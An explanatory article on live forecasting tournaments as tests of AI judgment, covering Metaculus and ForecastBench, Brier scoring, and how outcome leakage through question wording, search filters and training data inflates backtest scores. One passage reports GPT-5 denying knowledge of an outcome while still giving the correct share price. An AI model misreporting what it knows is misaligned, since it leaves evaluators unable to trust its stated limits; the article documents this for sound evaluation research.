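# Live forecasting tournaments as tests of AI judgment

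## What a live forecasting tournament is

A live forecasting tournament is a contest in predicting future events. The organizers publish questions, the entrants answer with probabilities, and the organizers score the answers once the outcomes are known. Such contests began as a way of testing human experts. Since 2024 AI systems have competed in them too, because these contests have an advantage over most tests of AI. The answers cannot be in a system's training data, since nobody knows them when the organizers publish the questions.

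The AI systems are large language models, the kind behind ChatGPT and Claude, which learn from very large collections of text. Developers usually put the model inside a scaffold, a program that searches the news, gives the model the question, often several times, and combines the answers into one forecast. The model and scaffold together are called a forecasting bot.

### One question from opening to score

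Metaculus, an online forecasting platform, ran a tournament for bots from January 7 to April 15, 2026. Its examples of typical questions from the season include whether OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, would "file an initial registration statement (S-1) with the SEC" for an initial public offering before March 15, 2026. An S-1 is the document in which an American company describes its business and finances to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) before it sells shares to the public.

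The wording specifies an act, an agency and a date, so it is much more precise than "Will OpenAI go public soon?" But a company can submit a draft S-1 confidentially and publish it only later, and it is unclear from the title alone whether a confidential draft counts. Metaculus therefore also gives each bot a paragraph of background, the resolution criteria and some fine print. "Resolution" means both the moment when the stated criteria settle a question's outcome and the outcome itself, as in "resolves Yes" or "resolves No".

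Other organizers have had to settle the same kind of detail in questions about OpenAI. Traders on a prediction market buy and sell contracts that pay out if an event happens. One such contract, listed by Struct, did count a confidential S-1, provided that OpenAI or a consensus of credible reporting confirmed it before the deadline. Good Judgment Open's *Will shares of OpenAI trade publicly before 1 January 2027?* (2025) accepts any route to the stock market but excludes trading in tokens and derivatives. Such care is not always enough, and Metaculus had to drop one of the hundred questions it gave to human forecasters that spring because an ambiguity prevented a clear resolution.

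A question then opens for forecasts. Metaculus launched one every two hours, day and night, and closed each after 90 minutes. Metaculus' *Spring 2026 AI Forecasting Benchmark Series* required bots to forecast without human involvement and to post their reasoning with each forecast.

*A reported OpenAI IPO later this year may test investor tolerance* (Nolan, 2026), which a bot could have found at the end of January, said that OpenAI was reportedly aiming to list in the fourth quarter and holding informal talks with Wall Street banks. With the listing that far off, a filing by mid-March seemed early. But OpenAI was also reportedly racing its rival Anthropic to go public, and a company can file confidentially months before its shares trade. A forecaster had to turn considerations like these into a probability.

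Metaculus's own bots use a simple program that collects a summary of recent news and passes it to the model with the question and the day's date. Before giving a probability, the model has to write down how much time is left, what the outcome would be if nothing changed, and one scenario for each answer. The prompt includes a reminder that good forecasters lean toward the status quo, which here meant no filing. The program repeats this five times and submits a combination of the probabilities.

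OpenAI had not announced a filing by March 15, so the answer to the question was No. It announced one twelve weeks later, on June 8, explaining, "We expect it to leak so we're just announcing it" (Bonifacic, 2026, *OpenAI files SEC paperwork to go public*).

The simplest way to score a forecast on such a question is the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability and the outcome. Karger, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *ForecastBench*, write it as

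(f − o)²

where f is the forecast, between 0 and 1, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better. A bot that gave the OpenAI filing 10% would score (0.1 − 0)² = 0.01, and one that gave it 40% would score 0.16. A forecast of 70% scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it does not. Anyone who always answers 50% scores 0.25 every time, whatever happens, which makes 0.25 a natural mark for knowing nothing. Metaculus ranks its entrants by a different score, which compares each forecaster's probability with the probabilities of the others, but it works from the same two ingredients, a stated probability and an outcome.

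One score is weak evidence of a forecaster's skill. Someone who gave the filing a 40% chance may have been right, since events with a 40% chance happen less than half the time. Skill becomes clear only over many questions, and one sign of it is calibration, the agreement between stated probabilities and how often such events occur. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives many events a 10% chance, about one in ten of them happens.

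A useful forecaster has to be well calibrated and also give high probabilities to events that go on to happen and low ones to the rest. In the spring 2026 season, 33% of the yes-or-no questions resolved Yes, so a bot that answered 33% to every one would have been perfectly calibrated over the season as a whole. It would also have been useless, because its forecasts wouldn't have shown which events were more likely. Its average Brier score would have been about 0.22, barely better than the 0.25 it would have got by always answering 50%.

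About three in ten of the season's questions asked for a number, such as the average US price of regular gasoline in April 2026 ($4.103 a gallon). Some offered several options, such as where March 2026 would rank among the warmest Marches on record (second or third). Some asked whether an existing situation would last. For example, Metaculus asked whether Anthropic would be a designated supply chain risk on May 1. The US government gives this label to suppliers it treats as a security danger. O'Brien and Toropin (2026) reported in *Pentagon officially defines Anthropic as ‘supply chain risk’* that the Pentagon had already applied the label by early March, so anyone who answered after that had to judge whether it would last until May 1, which it did.

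Metaculus also used ten of its Pro Forecasters (Pros) as a human benchmark on 99 of the season's 297 scored questions. It chooses Pros for their experience and their record on the platform. The Pros had three days for each question and could discuss it among themselves. The bots answered in the last hour and a half of those three days, and Metaculus hid the Pros' forecasts so that no bot could copy them.

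### Why a fixed set of questions ages

By the summer of 2026, the date of the OpenAI filing was public, and a model trained on text from those months could answer the question from memory. A model's training cutoff is the date after which its training data should contain nothing. The question tests forecasting in a model with a cutoff in December 2025, which has to predict what OpenAI will do by March, but it may only test recall in a model with a cutoff in July 2026.

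Researchers can still test a model on past events if they choose events later than its training cutoff. In this kind of test, called a backtest, the questions have already resolved, but the model is supposed to have only the information available at some earlier date. If information about the outcome reaches the model through its training data, search results or the question itself, the test is contaminated, a problem also called leakage. The score then reflects both foresight and recall, and it is hard to tell how much each contributed.

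Even a clean backtest soon goes out of date. Karger and colleagues give the example of a question on whether anyone would detonate a nuclear weapon in 2023. It resolved on January 1, 2024, so it is a fair test only for models with a cutoff before the end of 2023. They also point to a set of questions that Danny Halawi and colleagues published in 2024, all of which had resolved between June 2023 and January 2024. By the end of 2024, the newest models had cutoffs later than that. Developers retrain their models on recent text because users want up-to-date answers, and each time they do, some of the old questions become useless for testing the new model.

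Karger and colleagues raise two further objections to fixed question sets. First, a model's stated cutoff is usually an estimate based on the dates of the text used in the first and largest stage of training. Later stages can add newer facts, so training may have included the answer to a question that was resolved after the stated cutoff. Second, developers have a financial interest in high scores. When the questions and answers are public and never change, a developer can fit a system to them, deliberately or by trying many versions and keeping the best, and outsiders will find this hard to detect.

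A question about the future avoids these problems on the day it is asked because its outcome does not exist yet. An imprecise cutoff does no harm, and developers cannot fit a system to the answer. The question loses this protection once it resolves, so the organizers of a live test need a constant supply of new ones. Karger and colleagues designed ForecastBench, their live benchmark, to release 1,000 questions every two weeks and give developers 24 hours to answer them. Metaculus planned 300 to 500 questions for each season of its main tournament.

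The main drawback of a live tournament is the wait for results. Some ForecastBench questions resolve after a week, others after ten years. A backtest gives its result as soon as the model finishes answering, which makes it much more practical for improving a bot. Bot makers whom Metaculus surveyed after the spring 2026 season recommended testing on real resolved questions, but also warned against trusting naive backtests.

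The choice of method has affected the debate over how good AI forecasters are. In *FutureEval* (2026), a post on its research from April and May, Metaculus objected that all outside claims of bots matching the best humans rested on backtests, and that nobody had reproduced them on live questions. That objection became much weaker in September, when Wilson (2026) published the results of Metaculus's live tournament from that spring in *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone*.

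### From expert judgment to bot tournaments

The psychologist Philip Tetlock began testing judgment this way long before language models existed. According to *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* (Harford, 2026), Tetlock noticed in the 1980s that highly respected analysts disagreed fundamentally about how the cold war was going and what would come next. He collected checkable political and economic predictions from a widening range of experts and waited to see which came true. In his 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment*, he reported that the specialists had done barely better than random guessing.

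From 2011 to 2015, the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity, which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, ran a much larger tournament in which university teams forecast hundreds of geopolitical questions. The Good Judgment Project, which Tetlock led with the psychologist Barbara Mellers, won. It had recruited thousands of volunteers, and it found that roughly the top 2% tended to stay ahead from year to year. Tetlock called these people superforecasters and described their habits in *Superforecasting* (2015), written with Dan Gardner. Superforecasters have been the usual human standard for forecasting ever since.

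Researchers first tested language models on such questions at scale in a backtest. In 2022, Andy Zou and colleagues released Autocast, which pairs thousands of questions from forecasting tournaments with an archive of news articles sorted by date, so that a model could read only articles published before a given day. The models of the time did far worse than human crowds.

Live tests came in 2024, when Karger and colleagues gave 200 ForecastBench questions to superforecasters, members of the public and language models. The superforecasters beat the best model by a statistically significant margin, and the leading models did only about as well as the public's median forecast. Metaculus held its first bot tournament in the third quarter of that year, and its Pro forecasters clearly beat the bots.

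Both projects are still running. The Forecasting Research Institute, whose president is Tetlock, runs ForecastBench. Metaculus runs FutureEval, which includes its bot tournaments, its human benchmark and a leaderboard of models that all use the same fixed prompt. Metaculus introduced the FutureEval name in February 2026. Metaculus also runs the Metaculus Cup, in which people and AI systems compete directly each season. Each season has about fifty questions, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*.

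### What a good score could show

AI systems now score close to expert human forecasters. The institute titled its 2026 findings *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) put the Pros' lead over a team of the ten best bots at 0.26 points per question, well within the range of chance.

A bot's score depends on the model's forecasting skill, but also on the quality of its search results, any human forecasts it can find and copy, and luck. The comparison with people can also be indirect. Harford points out that the superforecasters on ForecastBench answered their questions in 2024 and that today's systems are answering different ones, so the institute has to adjust for the difficulty of each set.

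Harford sees live forecasting tournaments as a continuation of Tetlock's original purpose, which was to find out whether expertise was real. Experts and language models are both good at plausible explanations, and an outcome that neither could have looked up is a check on them. But the tournaments leave out some kinds of judgment, because organizers can only score questions that have a definite answer by a definite date. They can score whether OpenAI would file by March 15, but not whether filing would be wise, which is what the company's directors had to decide. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, argues that researchers now need to learn how far AI's success on ordinary questions carries over to other kinds, and begins with conditional ones, such as how an election result would change the chances of a stock market crash. People making a decision mostly need answers to conditional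 questions, because they are comparing what would follow from each of their options, and only one of those options will be tried.

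## How answers leak into tests on past events, and what asking in advance prevents

A backtest measures foresight only if the model knows nothing that happened after the date it is forecasting from. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) examined the datasets and search tools researchers had used for backtests and found that this condition often failed. Information about outcomes leaked in through the choice of questions, the wording of questions written afterwards, the search results and the training data. They argued that nobody could tell how much of a good score came from forecasting, though they did not prove that any published result was wrong.

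### Clues in the questions

Suppose a time traveller from 2035 asks someone today whether people will find alien life before 2040, and can already grade the reply. The answer must be yes, because if nobody had found any by 2035, the question would still be open. Paleka and colleagues call this logical leakage, because the answer follows from the fact that someone can already grade the question.

Their more realistic example is a question from 2021 on whether Queen Elizabeth II would live to be 100. She died in 2022, so a researcher building a backtest in 2025 would find the question resolved and might well include it. But she would not have turned 100 until 2026, so a model that knows the test is from 2025 can rule out a yes without knowing anything about her health.

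In the Halawi dataset, at least 3.8% of the questions give away their answer because no other answer could have been confirmed yet. One asked whether Sudan would have a civil war before 2036, and only a yes could have been confirmed by January 2024, when the dataset ends. In another dataset, PROPHET, the share was at least 10%. A model that answered these questions perfectly because of this flaw, instead of scoring 0.20 on them, would improve its average Brier score by about 0.008 on the first dataset and 0.02 on the second. These gains are modest but large enough to reorder models with close scores. Keeping only questions for which every possible answer could have been confirmed by the time of the test prevents this, but it removes most long-range questions.

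Questions written after the fact can give away their answers in a different way. Hui Dai and colleagues used a language model to turn news articles into questions that somebody could supposedly have asked before the news broke. One was whether a body would be found in a trash can on a particular block of Omira Street in Detroit in early November 2024. Nobody would think to ask that unless it had happened. Paleka and colleagues judged that over 90% of the questions in the dataset have this problem, though they admit that the judgment is subjective. Writing questions from later news also leaves out some that a forecaster might reasonably have faced. In 2024, one such question might have been what a company's revenue would be in the third quarter of 2025. If the company closed in January 2025, the right answer is zero, but few articles about it will appear afterwards, so nobody will generate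 the question.

Paleka and colleagues measured how much these clues help by training a small language model from 2021 on the earlier questions in the dataset and testing it on the later ones. They gave it no news to read, so it could not have known about the events. On questions with four options, where guessing gets 25% right, it got up to 80%. When they regenerated the questions with a newer model and better prompts, the 2021 model still got 55%. On yes-or-no questions that people had written for Metaculus and Manifold, another forecasting platform, it got 55% and 59%, against 50% for guessing. So questions written in advance by people also contain some clues, but far fewer.

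### Search results from the future

In a backtest, a bot's web search must return only what was available at the earlier date. Researchers usually rely on the search engine's date filter for this, but the filter uses the date the engine has for a page, which can be wrong or irrelevant.

El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, measured how often date-filtered searches return later information. They took 393 resolved Metaculus questions, collected about a hundred pages for each with the filter set to the day the question opened, and had a language model check the pages for later information. At least one page revealed the answer for 41% of the questions with Google's filter and 55% with DuckDuckGo's. These figures rise to 71% and 81% if pages that allowed a strong inference about the answer are included.

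One question, opened in November 2021, was whether North Korea would launch another intercontinental ballistic missile before 2024. The filter let through a missile database first published in 2017, whose owners kept adding launches until 2023. It also let through a 2016 article that appeared next to a list of related stories, including one about a launch in December 2023. For a question on whether another country would join NATO before 2024, the results included a page marked as last updated in 2020 that mentioned Finland's entry in 2023. A CNN timeline of conflict between the United States and Iran revealed the answer to a question about a war by 2024, because it ran up to 2025 and showed no war.

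Leaks are more common for older questions because pages have had longer to change. About 46% of the pages retrieved for questions from 2021 contained later information, compared with about 27% for questions from 2025.

El Lahib and colleagues then gave the pages to gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model that anyone can run, and had it forecast 93 questions from after its training cutoff. Its Brier score was 0.242 with clean pages, hardly better than always answering 50%, and improved to 0.108 with only the strongly leaking pages. This is close to a worst case, because they chose questions with at least one page that revealed the answer and left out the clean pages that would normally appear alongside the leaking ones.

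An experiment that began in September 2026 came closer to the conditions of a real backtest. Tao, Li and Fan (2026), in *ForecastGym*, followed 150 questions from the prediction markets Polymarket and Kalshi for two weeks. While the questions were open, their program searched the web every two days using four commercial search services and saved the results. Later they picked 60 questions that had settled and reran the same searches, with date filters set to the day of the last saved search.

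A service called Exa did worst, with results that all but stated the outcome on 92% of the questions. Its filter removed pages with a later date but let through pages with no date, which made up 61% of its results. Without the filter, the results gave away the outcome on 90% of the questions, so the filter didn't reduce the leaks. The filters of two other services, Tavily and Serper, did help, but their results still revealed the outcome on 60% and 43% of the questions.

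Tao and colleagues had Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash forecast from these pages. It scored 0.080 on Exa's filtered results and 0.224 on the results saved live, where lower is better. That comparison overstates the effect a little, because the saved results came from a different search service, Tavily. When Tavily supplied both sets, the model scored 0.137 on results retrieved after the event and 0.224 on those saved before it. Market prices scored 0.176 across the full set of questions, and no model in the study matched them on evidence saved live, but the same model reading leaked pages would have seemed to beat them easily. Most of the 60 questions were about sports and culture, where publishers often replace a match preview with a report of the result at the same address. Slower-moving political questions may leak less.

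Search results can leak answers even when every page predates the event. When Paleka and colleagues searched Google for "jan 6" and asked for pages from before 2020, the results were full of American politics, including an article on how the Electoral College works. Before the attack on the Capitol on January 6, 2021, there was little reason to connect that date with politics. A search for "wuhan" limited to the time before December 2018 prominently featured the city's Institute of Virology. Paleka and colleagues strongly suspect that the search engine ranked old pages by what people later found important, so an odd topic at the top of the results could give a model a hint. They cannot prove this, since nobody can run the search engine of 2018 for comparison. Deleting suspicious pages would not help, because the pages really are old. An old ranking system or plain keyword matching would fix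 the problem, but both search less well.

Checking each piece of evidence reduces the more obvious leaks. Zhang, Chen and Stadie (2026), in *All Leaks Count, Some Count More*, split models' explanations into single claims, looked up when each claim became public, and weighted it by how much it moved the forecast. They used 827 questions that had resolved after the models' cutoffs, so the models could get later information only through search. With date-filtered search, 17–19% of the reasoning that drove the forecasts depended on later information, compared with less than 1% without search. When a checker removed claims that relied on later information before the final forecast, the share fell to 3–4%. Tan, Parmar and colleagues (2026), in *LEAF*, had 47 specialists audit 500 news items that an AI system had collected for a forecasting test. They found information from after the forecast date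 in 8.6% of the items. That share fell to 1.6% when two AI fact-checkers had to agree on when each item became public.

Filtering out updated articles can also make a model look better than it should. An article may have pointed toward the wrong outcome before its publisher updated it, and discarding it removes evidence that would have misled an honest forecaster.

### What a training cutoff guarantees

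Outcomes can also leak through a model's training data, without any search. Developers publish training cutoffs to warn users when answers may be out of date, but they don't guarantee that the data contains nothing later. A version of OpenAI's GPT-4o from August 2024 gave its cutoff as October 2023 and answered that it had no knowledge of a meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping that year. When Paleka and colleagues told it that its cutoff was November 2023, it gave the correct date, November 15. This may have been a good guess, since newspapers had discussed the visit in October.

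The release date is the only firm limit on what a model could have learned in training, because its internal parameters normally stay fixed afterward. A company can still add newer facts to the instructions the model receives with each conversation. Anthropic reportedly did this with a Claude model whose cutoff was November 2024, telling it that Donald Trump had taken office in January 2025. A cautious researcher would therefore use only events from at least a few months after the stated cutoff, or from after the release date. But developers now release models sooner after their cutoffs and replace them faster, which leaves fewer months of events to test them on.

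The reliability of stated knowledge cutoffs seems to depend on the kind of fact. In *LLMs Don't Know What They Know*, Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested several models on 2,226 American economic facts from 1999 to 2026, such as monthly inflation, share prices and interest rate decisions. GPT-5's knowledge ended in the third quarter of 2024, in line with OpenAI's stated cutoff. Meta's Llama-3.3-70B did no better than chance on facts after mid-2021, although its stated cutoff was December 2023. For these facts, then, it was mostly safe to assume that a model knew nothing after its stated cutoff. The same may not hold for elections or wars, which far more people write about than a share's closing price.

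Asking the model what it knows was much less reliable. GPT-5 picked the right value for 76% of the facts that Qian and colleagues used to measure knowledge, compared with about 27% expected from guessing. Yet it marked only 38% of all the facts as known, and it was still right on 61% of those it marked as unknown. Many backtests tell the model to answer as if it were some earlier date. With that instruction, the share of answers GPT-5 marked as known fell from 39% to 1%, but its accuracy fell only from 76% to 75%. In one case, GPT-5 was told to assume that it was December 31, 2020 and predict Intel's share price at the end of the following month. It denied knowing the outcome but picked the correct price, $55.51, which would have counted as an impressive forecast in a backtest.

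### Why scores before and after the cutoff cannot settle the matter

The usual check for leakage is to compare a model's scores on events from before and after its training cutoff. A model that does much better on the earlier events seems to have memorized their outcomes. Tan and colleagues found that models were 147% better at predicting share price trends from before their cutoffs than trends from after them, and attributed the difference to memorization.

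Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, show that a drop in accuracy over time does not prove that a model was trained on the answers, because accuracy also drops as the model's background knowledge goes out of date. For a model trained up to February, information about who holds which office and what they have just promised is still current in March, but much of it has changed by December. Zhang and Stadie scored five leading models only on ForecastBench questions that had resolved at least 30 days after the models' cutoffs, so none of the outcomes could have been in the training data. Four of the five still did clearly better on the earlier half of the questions, by 0.044 to 0.061 on a Brier scale measured against the crowd's forecasts, and the usual check would have wrongly flagged all four as contaminated.

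The proof behind this is short. Call the model's measured error on questions from before the cutoff m. It equals the error the model would have made with honest knowledge alone, m₀, minus the reduction due to leakage, L:

m = m₀ − L

A backtest measures a model's score but not how much leakage improved it. Suppose a model has a Brier score of 0.15 on questions from before its cutoff and 0.20 on later ones, where lower is better. There may have been no leakage, and the model's knowledge may simply have been fresher for the earlier questions. Its error without leakage may have been 0.20 throughout, with leakage removing 0.05. Or the earlier questions may have been harder, with an error of 0.30 that leakage cut by 0.15. Since a Brier score cannot exceed 1, leakage could in principle have removed anything from 0 to 0.85, and Zhang and Stadie prove that every value in that range fits the same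 data. Adding questions makes the 0.15 more precise but does not narrow the range. For the same reason, equal scores before and after the cutoff do not show that a backtest is free of leakage.

Detecting leakage requires information from outside the backtest, such as a reliably known training cutoff. A model's background knowledge becomes outdated gradually, but its memorized outcomes stop at the cutoff, so a sudden rise in error from questions about events just before the cutoff to those just after it suggests leakage. This comparison measures leakage only near the cutoff, and it fails if the stated date is wrong by much.

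The other option is to compare the suspect model with a control, a second model that cannot have seen any of the outcomes. If the suspect model's error rises by 0.06 from the earlier period to the later one and the control's rises by 0.04, the estimated leakage is the difference, 0.02. The control can be a worse forecaster overall, but without leakage the two models' performance has to change over time in the same way. A weak model makes a bad control because recent knowledge hardly improves its forecasts. When Zhang and Stadie compared a 2026 model with the old GPT-3.5-Turbo, they found an apparent leak of 0.055. With GPT-5 as the control, chosen because its scores followed a similar pattern over time, they found no significant leak.

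They also worked out how much a partial leak is worth. Suppose leaked information moves a forecast some fraction w of the way from the honest probability to the true outcome. If the honest Brier score is b₀, the remaining error is (1 − w)²·b₀, and the leak has removed

b₀ − (1 − w)²·b₀ = b₀·w(2 − w)

If a forecaster without leaked information gives 30% to an event that then happens, the squared error is (0.3 − 1)² = 0.49. A leak of strength w = 0.5 moves the forecast halfway to 100%, to 65%, and reduces the error to (0.65 − 1)² = 0.1225, which is 75% lower. A leak of strength 0.3 moves the forecast only to 51% but still removes 51% of the error. A model can therefore get a flattering score from a vague association picked up from later text, even if it doesn't remember the outcome.

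By the same formula, an honest forecast of 90% would have had an error of only 0.01, and a leak could have removed no more than that. Leaks improve scores most on surprises, where an honest forecaster does badly. A backtest with a few leaked surprises can be more misleading than one with many leaked answers to predictable questions, so the percentage of contaminated questions is a poor guide to the size of the problem.

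This assumes that leaks push forecasts toward the truth. To test the formula, Zhang and Stadie trained two copies of a model on the same extra text, which included news-style documents about forecasting questions, but removed the outcomes from one copy's documents. One document stating the outcome improved the Brier score by about 0.01, 16 documents by about 0.04, and 64 by 0.063. The gain was 13 times as large on the hardest fifth of the questions as on the easiest fifth. On the hardest fifth, the formula predicted a larger gain than the model achieved, because the model absorbed less of the leak on those questions.

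### What asking in advance prevents

All of these leaks can happen only after the outcome exists, and a live tournament collects its forecasts before then. When Metaculus opened its question about an OpenAI filing, both answers were still possible, so a bot could not deduce the answer from the fact that the question was asked. The people who wrote the question did not know the answer, so they could not hint at it. The search engine could only return pages that existed that day, ranked by what seemed important that day, so it didn't matter whether the pages had correct dates.

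The backtester has to find and close each leak separately and can never be sure of having found them all. The organizer of a live tournament only has to establish that the forecast arrived before the outcome was known, which is a matter of record-keeping and much easier to check than the contents of a training set. The test therefore depends heavily on the records and on determining when the outcome became known.

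### What asking in advance does not prevent

A question can stay open after its answer is more or less public. Tao and colleagues had a language model check the results they had saved live, and it flagged 10% of the questions as having their outcomes given away. Some of these were false alarms, but in others the outcome was already known, such as when a review score had passed the threshold in the question. In one case, critics' scores above the required level appeared the day after a release. The models found them and raised their forecasts sharply, while the market price stayed below 50%. This wasn't cheating, since the scores were public and human traders could have looked them up too, but it turned the question into a test of searching.

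Organizers try to avoid such questions. Tao and colleagues excluded those with a market price below 10% or above 90%, and stopped collecting evidence once an event had begun. Metaculus says the prompt for its own bots includes the statement that the resolution criteria "have not yet been satisfied". That statement is part of a fixed template, so its reliability depends on how well somebody checked the question before opening it.

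Bots can also gain an advantage by submitting or changing forecasts late. In its first bot tournament, in 2024, Metaculus kept each question open for 24 hours and scored only the forecast that stood at the end. A bot that answered in the last minute could use a day's more news than one that answered immediately. Metaculus has since cut the window to 90 minutes, which leaves little to gain from waiting. The organizer can enforce this limit because it receives the forecasts and records when they arrive. A developer's later claim that its system predicted something is much weaker evidence if no outside record shows when the prediction was made. Even honest records can mislead if the developer made many predictions and publishes only the good ones.

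It is harder to tell whether a person helped a bot with its forecast. Metaculus's 2024 rules barred owners from letting their own opinion on a question influence their bot's forecast. Owners could improve their bots during the season and test them on closed questions. They could not look at a bot's answer to an open question and then adjust the bot, which Metaculus treats as having a human in the loop. But outsiders can't tell these two kinds of adjustment apart. By 2026, Metaculus also required owners to let its staff inspect their code. Inspection can show how a bot works, but it may not show why its owner changed a prompt. The bot that won in spring 2026 is not open source, so the public has only its owner's description of it.

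Metaculus lets entrants in its competitions for people use AI tools as long as the final forecasts reflect their own decisions. Human scores from these competitions may therefore include some machine forecasting.

Asking in advance does not stop a bot from copying other people's forecasts, which are public before the event. In 2024, Metaculus hid its own crowd's forecast while questions were open, but explicitly allowed bots to use public forecasts from elsewhere.

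Asking a question in advance protects only the forecasts made before the event. OpenAI released GPT-6.1 Sol at the end of September 2026, after the events in the study by Tao and colleagues had taken place. The researchers ran it on the same saved evidence, and it scored slightly better than the other models. Its forecasts without any evidence gave no sign that it knew the outcomes, but the researchers still left it out of the ranking because its test was a backtest.

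### What backtests are still good for

The speed of a backtest is most useful to someone improving a bot, who can score two prompts on several hundred old questions in an afternoon. Leakage also matters less for this purpose than for a claim to match human experts, because it may help both versions about equally. Paleka and colleagues warn, however, that one version may exploit leaks better than the other, for example because it searches more. A sensible developer would use backtests to find promising changes and live questions to confirm them.

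A backtest can also be repeated under identical conditions, which a live tournament can't. The most direct way to do this safely is to save the evidence while the questions are open, as Tao and colleagues did, and let later models read it. The search requests for their two-week collection cost about $130. *Hindcast* (Ye, Dineen and colleagues, 2026) uses an existing archive instead. It replays settled Polymarket questions against a fixed copy of public Reddit posts, and the model can read only posts written before a date chosen for each question. When a new model comes out, the test can use newer questions without a new archive. Fixed evidence doesn't test how well a bot would have searched the open web. It also doesn't remove what a model learned in training, so the events still have to be later than the model's training cutoff.

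Finally, researchers can sometimes measure the leakage and correct for it, and they do not always find any. Zhang and Stadie compared five models whose scores looked suspicious in the usual before-and-after comparison against a matched control. None showed significant leakage, although the method could have missed leaks smaller than about 0.05 to 0.1 on the Brier scale. In a separate test, however, GPT-5.5's advantage dropped suddenly by 0.078 at its stated cutoff of December 2025, as it would if the model had remembered some earlier outcomes. That test needed forecasts that were certain to be free of leakage, so they used forecasts from ForecastBench's archive that two older GPT models had made on the same questions before anyone knew the outcomes.

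## Where the questions come from and how they are settled

ForecastBench finds and settles its questions almost entirely by software. The software copies questions that people have written for other platforms and generates more from public statistics. FutureEval has far fewer questions and relies mostly on people to write them. These choices affect what a test covers and how hard it is, so the same score can mean different things on different tests.

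### ForecastBench's automatic supply

Every day at midnight Universal Time, ForecastBench automatically adds new questions to its question bank and looks up the answers to old ones. It draws each test from this bank. When Karger and colleagues described the system in 2024, the bank held 6,435 questions from nine sources.

About a third of these were market questions, which the program copies from four forecasting platforms: Polymarket, Metaculus, Manifold and the RAND Forecasting Initiative. They are called market questions even though some of the platforms collect forecasts without any trading. The program favors questions with a lot of activity because they tend to be better. One market question from September 2025 was whether a human would set foot on Mars by 2030.

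The rest were dataset questions, which the program generates from five regularly updated sources. ACLED counts protests, riots and other conflict events around the world, FRED and DBnomics publish economic statistics, and Yahoo! Finance has share prices. The fifth source, Wikipedia, supplied a question on whether the swimmer Summer McIntosh would still hold a particular world record a month later. The program uses templates, so it can take a question on whether the number of protests in Niger will rise by at least 10% by a certain date and make another by changing the country.

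A language model sorts the questions by subject and removes poor ones. Every second Sunday, ForecastBench draws a new set, taking equal numbers from each source and spreading them across subjects. ACLED supplied half the question bank in 2024, so a simple random draw would have made the benchmark largely a test of predicting conflict statistics.

The program fixes each set ten days before the forecasts are due, which leaves time to survey human forecasters. It also records the market price or latest statistic on that day, and many of the AI systems receive this figure with the question. The figure is somewhat out of date by the deadline. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) found that, on 3,175 resolved market questions, the average Brier score was 0.084 for the price when the set was fixed and 0.077 for the price at the deadline.

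Forecasters give one forecast for each market question and up to eight for each dataset question, covering dates from a week to ten years after the deadline. The program settles dataset questions by looking up the figure for each date, and market questions by copying the platform's answer. Market questions can stay open for years, so the 2024 design gave forecasts a provisional score in the meantime by comparing them with the platform's latest crowd forecast. This provisional score rewards agreement with the crowd.

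Half of the 1,000 questions in each original set were pairs of other questions in the set. Forecasters had to give a probability for every combination of the two outcomes, such as the American stock market reaching a record high while the economy enters a recession. Good answers required judging how the events were connected. A pair of dataset questions required 32 forecasts, one for each of four combinations on each of eight dates, and a full set required about 11,250.

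By October 2025, a set had only 500 questions, 250 of each kind, according to *How well can large language models predict the future?* by Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger. The old sets had 500 single questions as well as the pairs, so the organizers seem to have dropped the pairs. All the questions were still yes-or-no. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute announced updated dataset questions and a new type, quantile questions, for that fall. A quantile question might ask for the figure that a share price has a 95% chance of staying below.

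### FutureEval's questions

Metaculus writes some questions specifically for its tournaments and takes others from its main site, where people are already forecasting. Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* reports that in spring 2026, 56% of the questions were yes-or-no, 31% asked for a number and 13% offered several options. The numeric questions require more of a bot than anything on ForecastBench, because it has to spread its probability over the whole range of possible values. A bot that expects gasoline to cost $4 a gallon also has to estimate how likely other prices are, such as $5.

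Each week, Metaculus randomly selected some of the upcoming questions to share with its Pros. People and bots therefore answered those same questions at about the same time, which is this design's main advantage over ForecastBench.

ForecastBench releases about 4,000 questions in the four months of a Metaculus season, roughly ten times as many as Metaculus does. Its advantage is smaller than that ratio suggests, because many of its questions are closely related. If the stock market falls sharply, questions about dozens of companies' share prices may all resolve the same way, and together they test a forecaster little more than one or two of them would. This can also happen on a smaller scale in FutureEval, where Metaculus gives less weight to some bot-only questions whose outcomes are likely to be linked.

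Metaculus also has two faster tests. Its model leaderboard uses most of the open questions on its main site, so Metaculus can update it continuously without a special set of questions. It also runs MiniBench, a series of two-week tournaments with about 60 questions each, for bot makers who want quick feedback. Software creates and resolves the MiniBench questions, so Metaculus expects the results to be slightly noisier.

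### Designs that gain speed or control

Some organizers rely even more heavily on existing sources. Prophet Arena takes its questions from prediction markets and covers politics, economics, entertainment and science. This provides variety with little work, since the questions are already written and will be settled on the markets. But Prophet Arena is limited to the questions available there, and the supply is uneven. FutureX, launched in 2025, automatically collects both questions and answers from websites and adds new questions every day. This makes it faster than ForecastBench, but it depends on software to produce clear questions and read the answers correctly.

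The questions in *LLM-SoccerArena* (Schröder, Schweisthal and colleagues, 2026) have almost no variety, because they all concern the 2026 men's soccer World Cup. Seven models forecast all 104 matches and answered 15 questions about the tournament as a whole, such as which team would win it. A match schedule provides a ready-made list of questions, each with a known time and an official result, so nobody has to think of the questions or wait months for the answers.

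The program registers each match and its settlement rule in advance. It asks the models for forecasts when a stage of the tournament opens, a day before kickoff, and two hours before kickoff. It records the time of each request and adds the official result only after storing the forecasts. The settlement rule uses the score after 90 minutes plus stoppage time, so a knockout match decided on penalties counts as a draw. A separate question covers which team advances.

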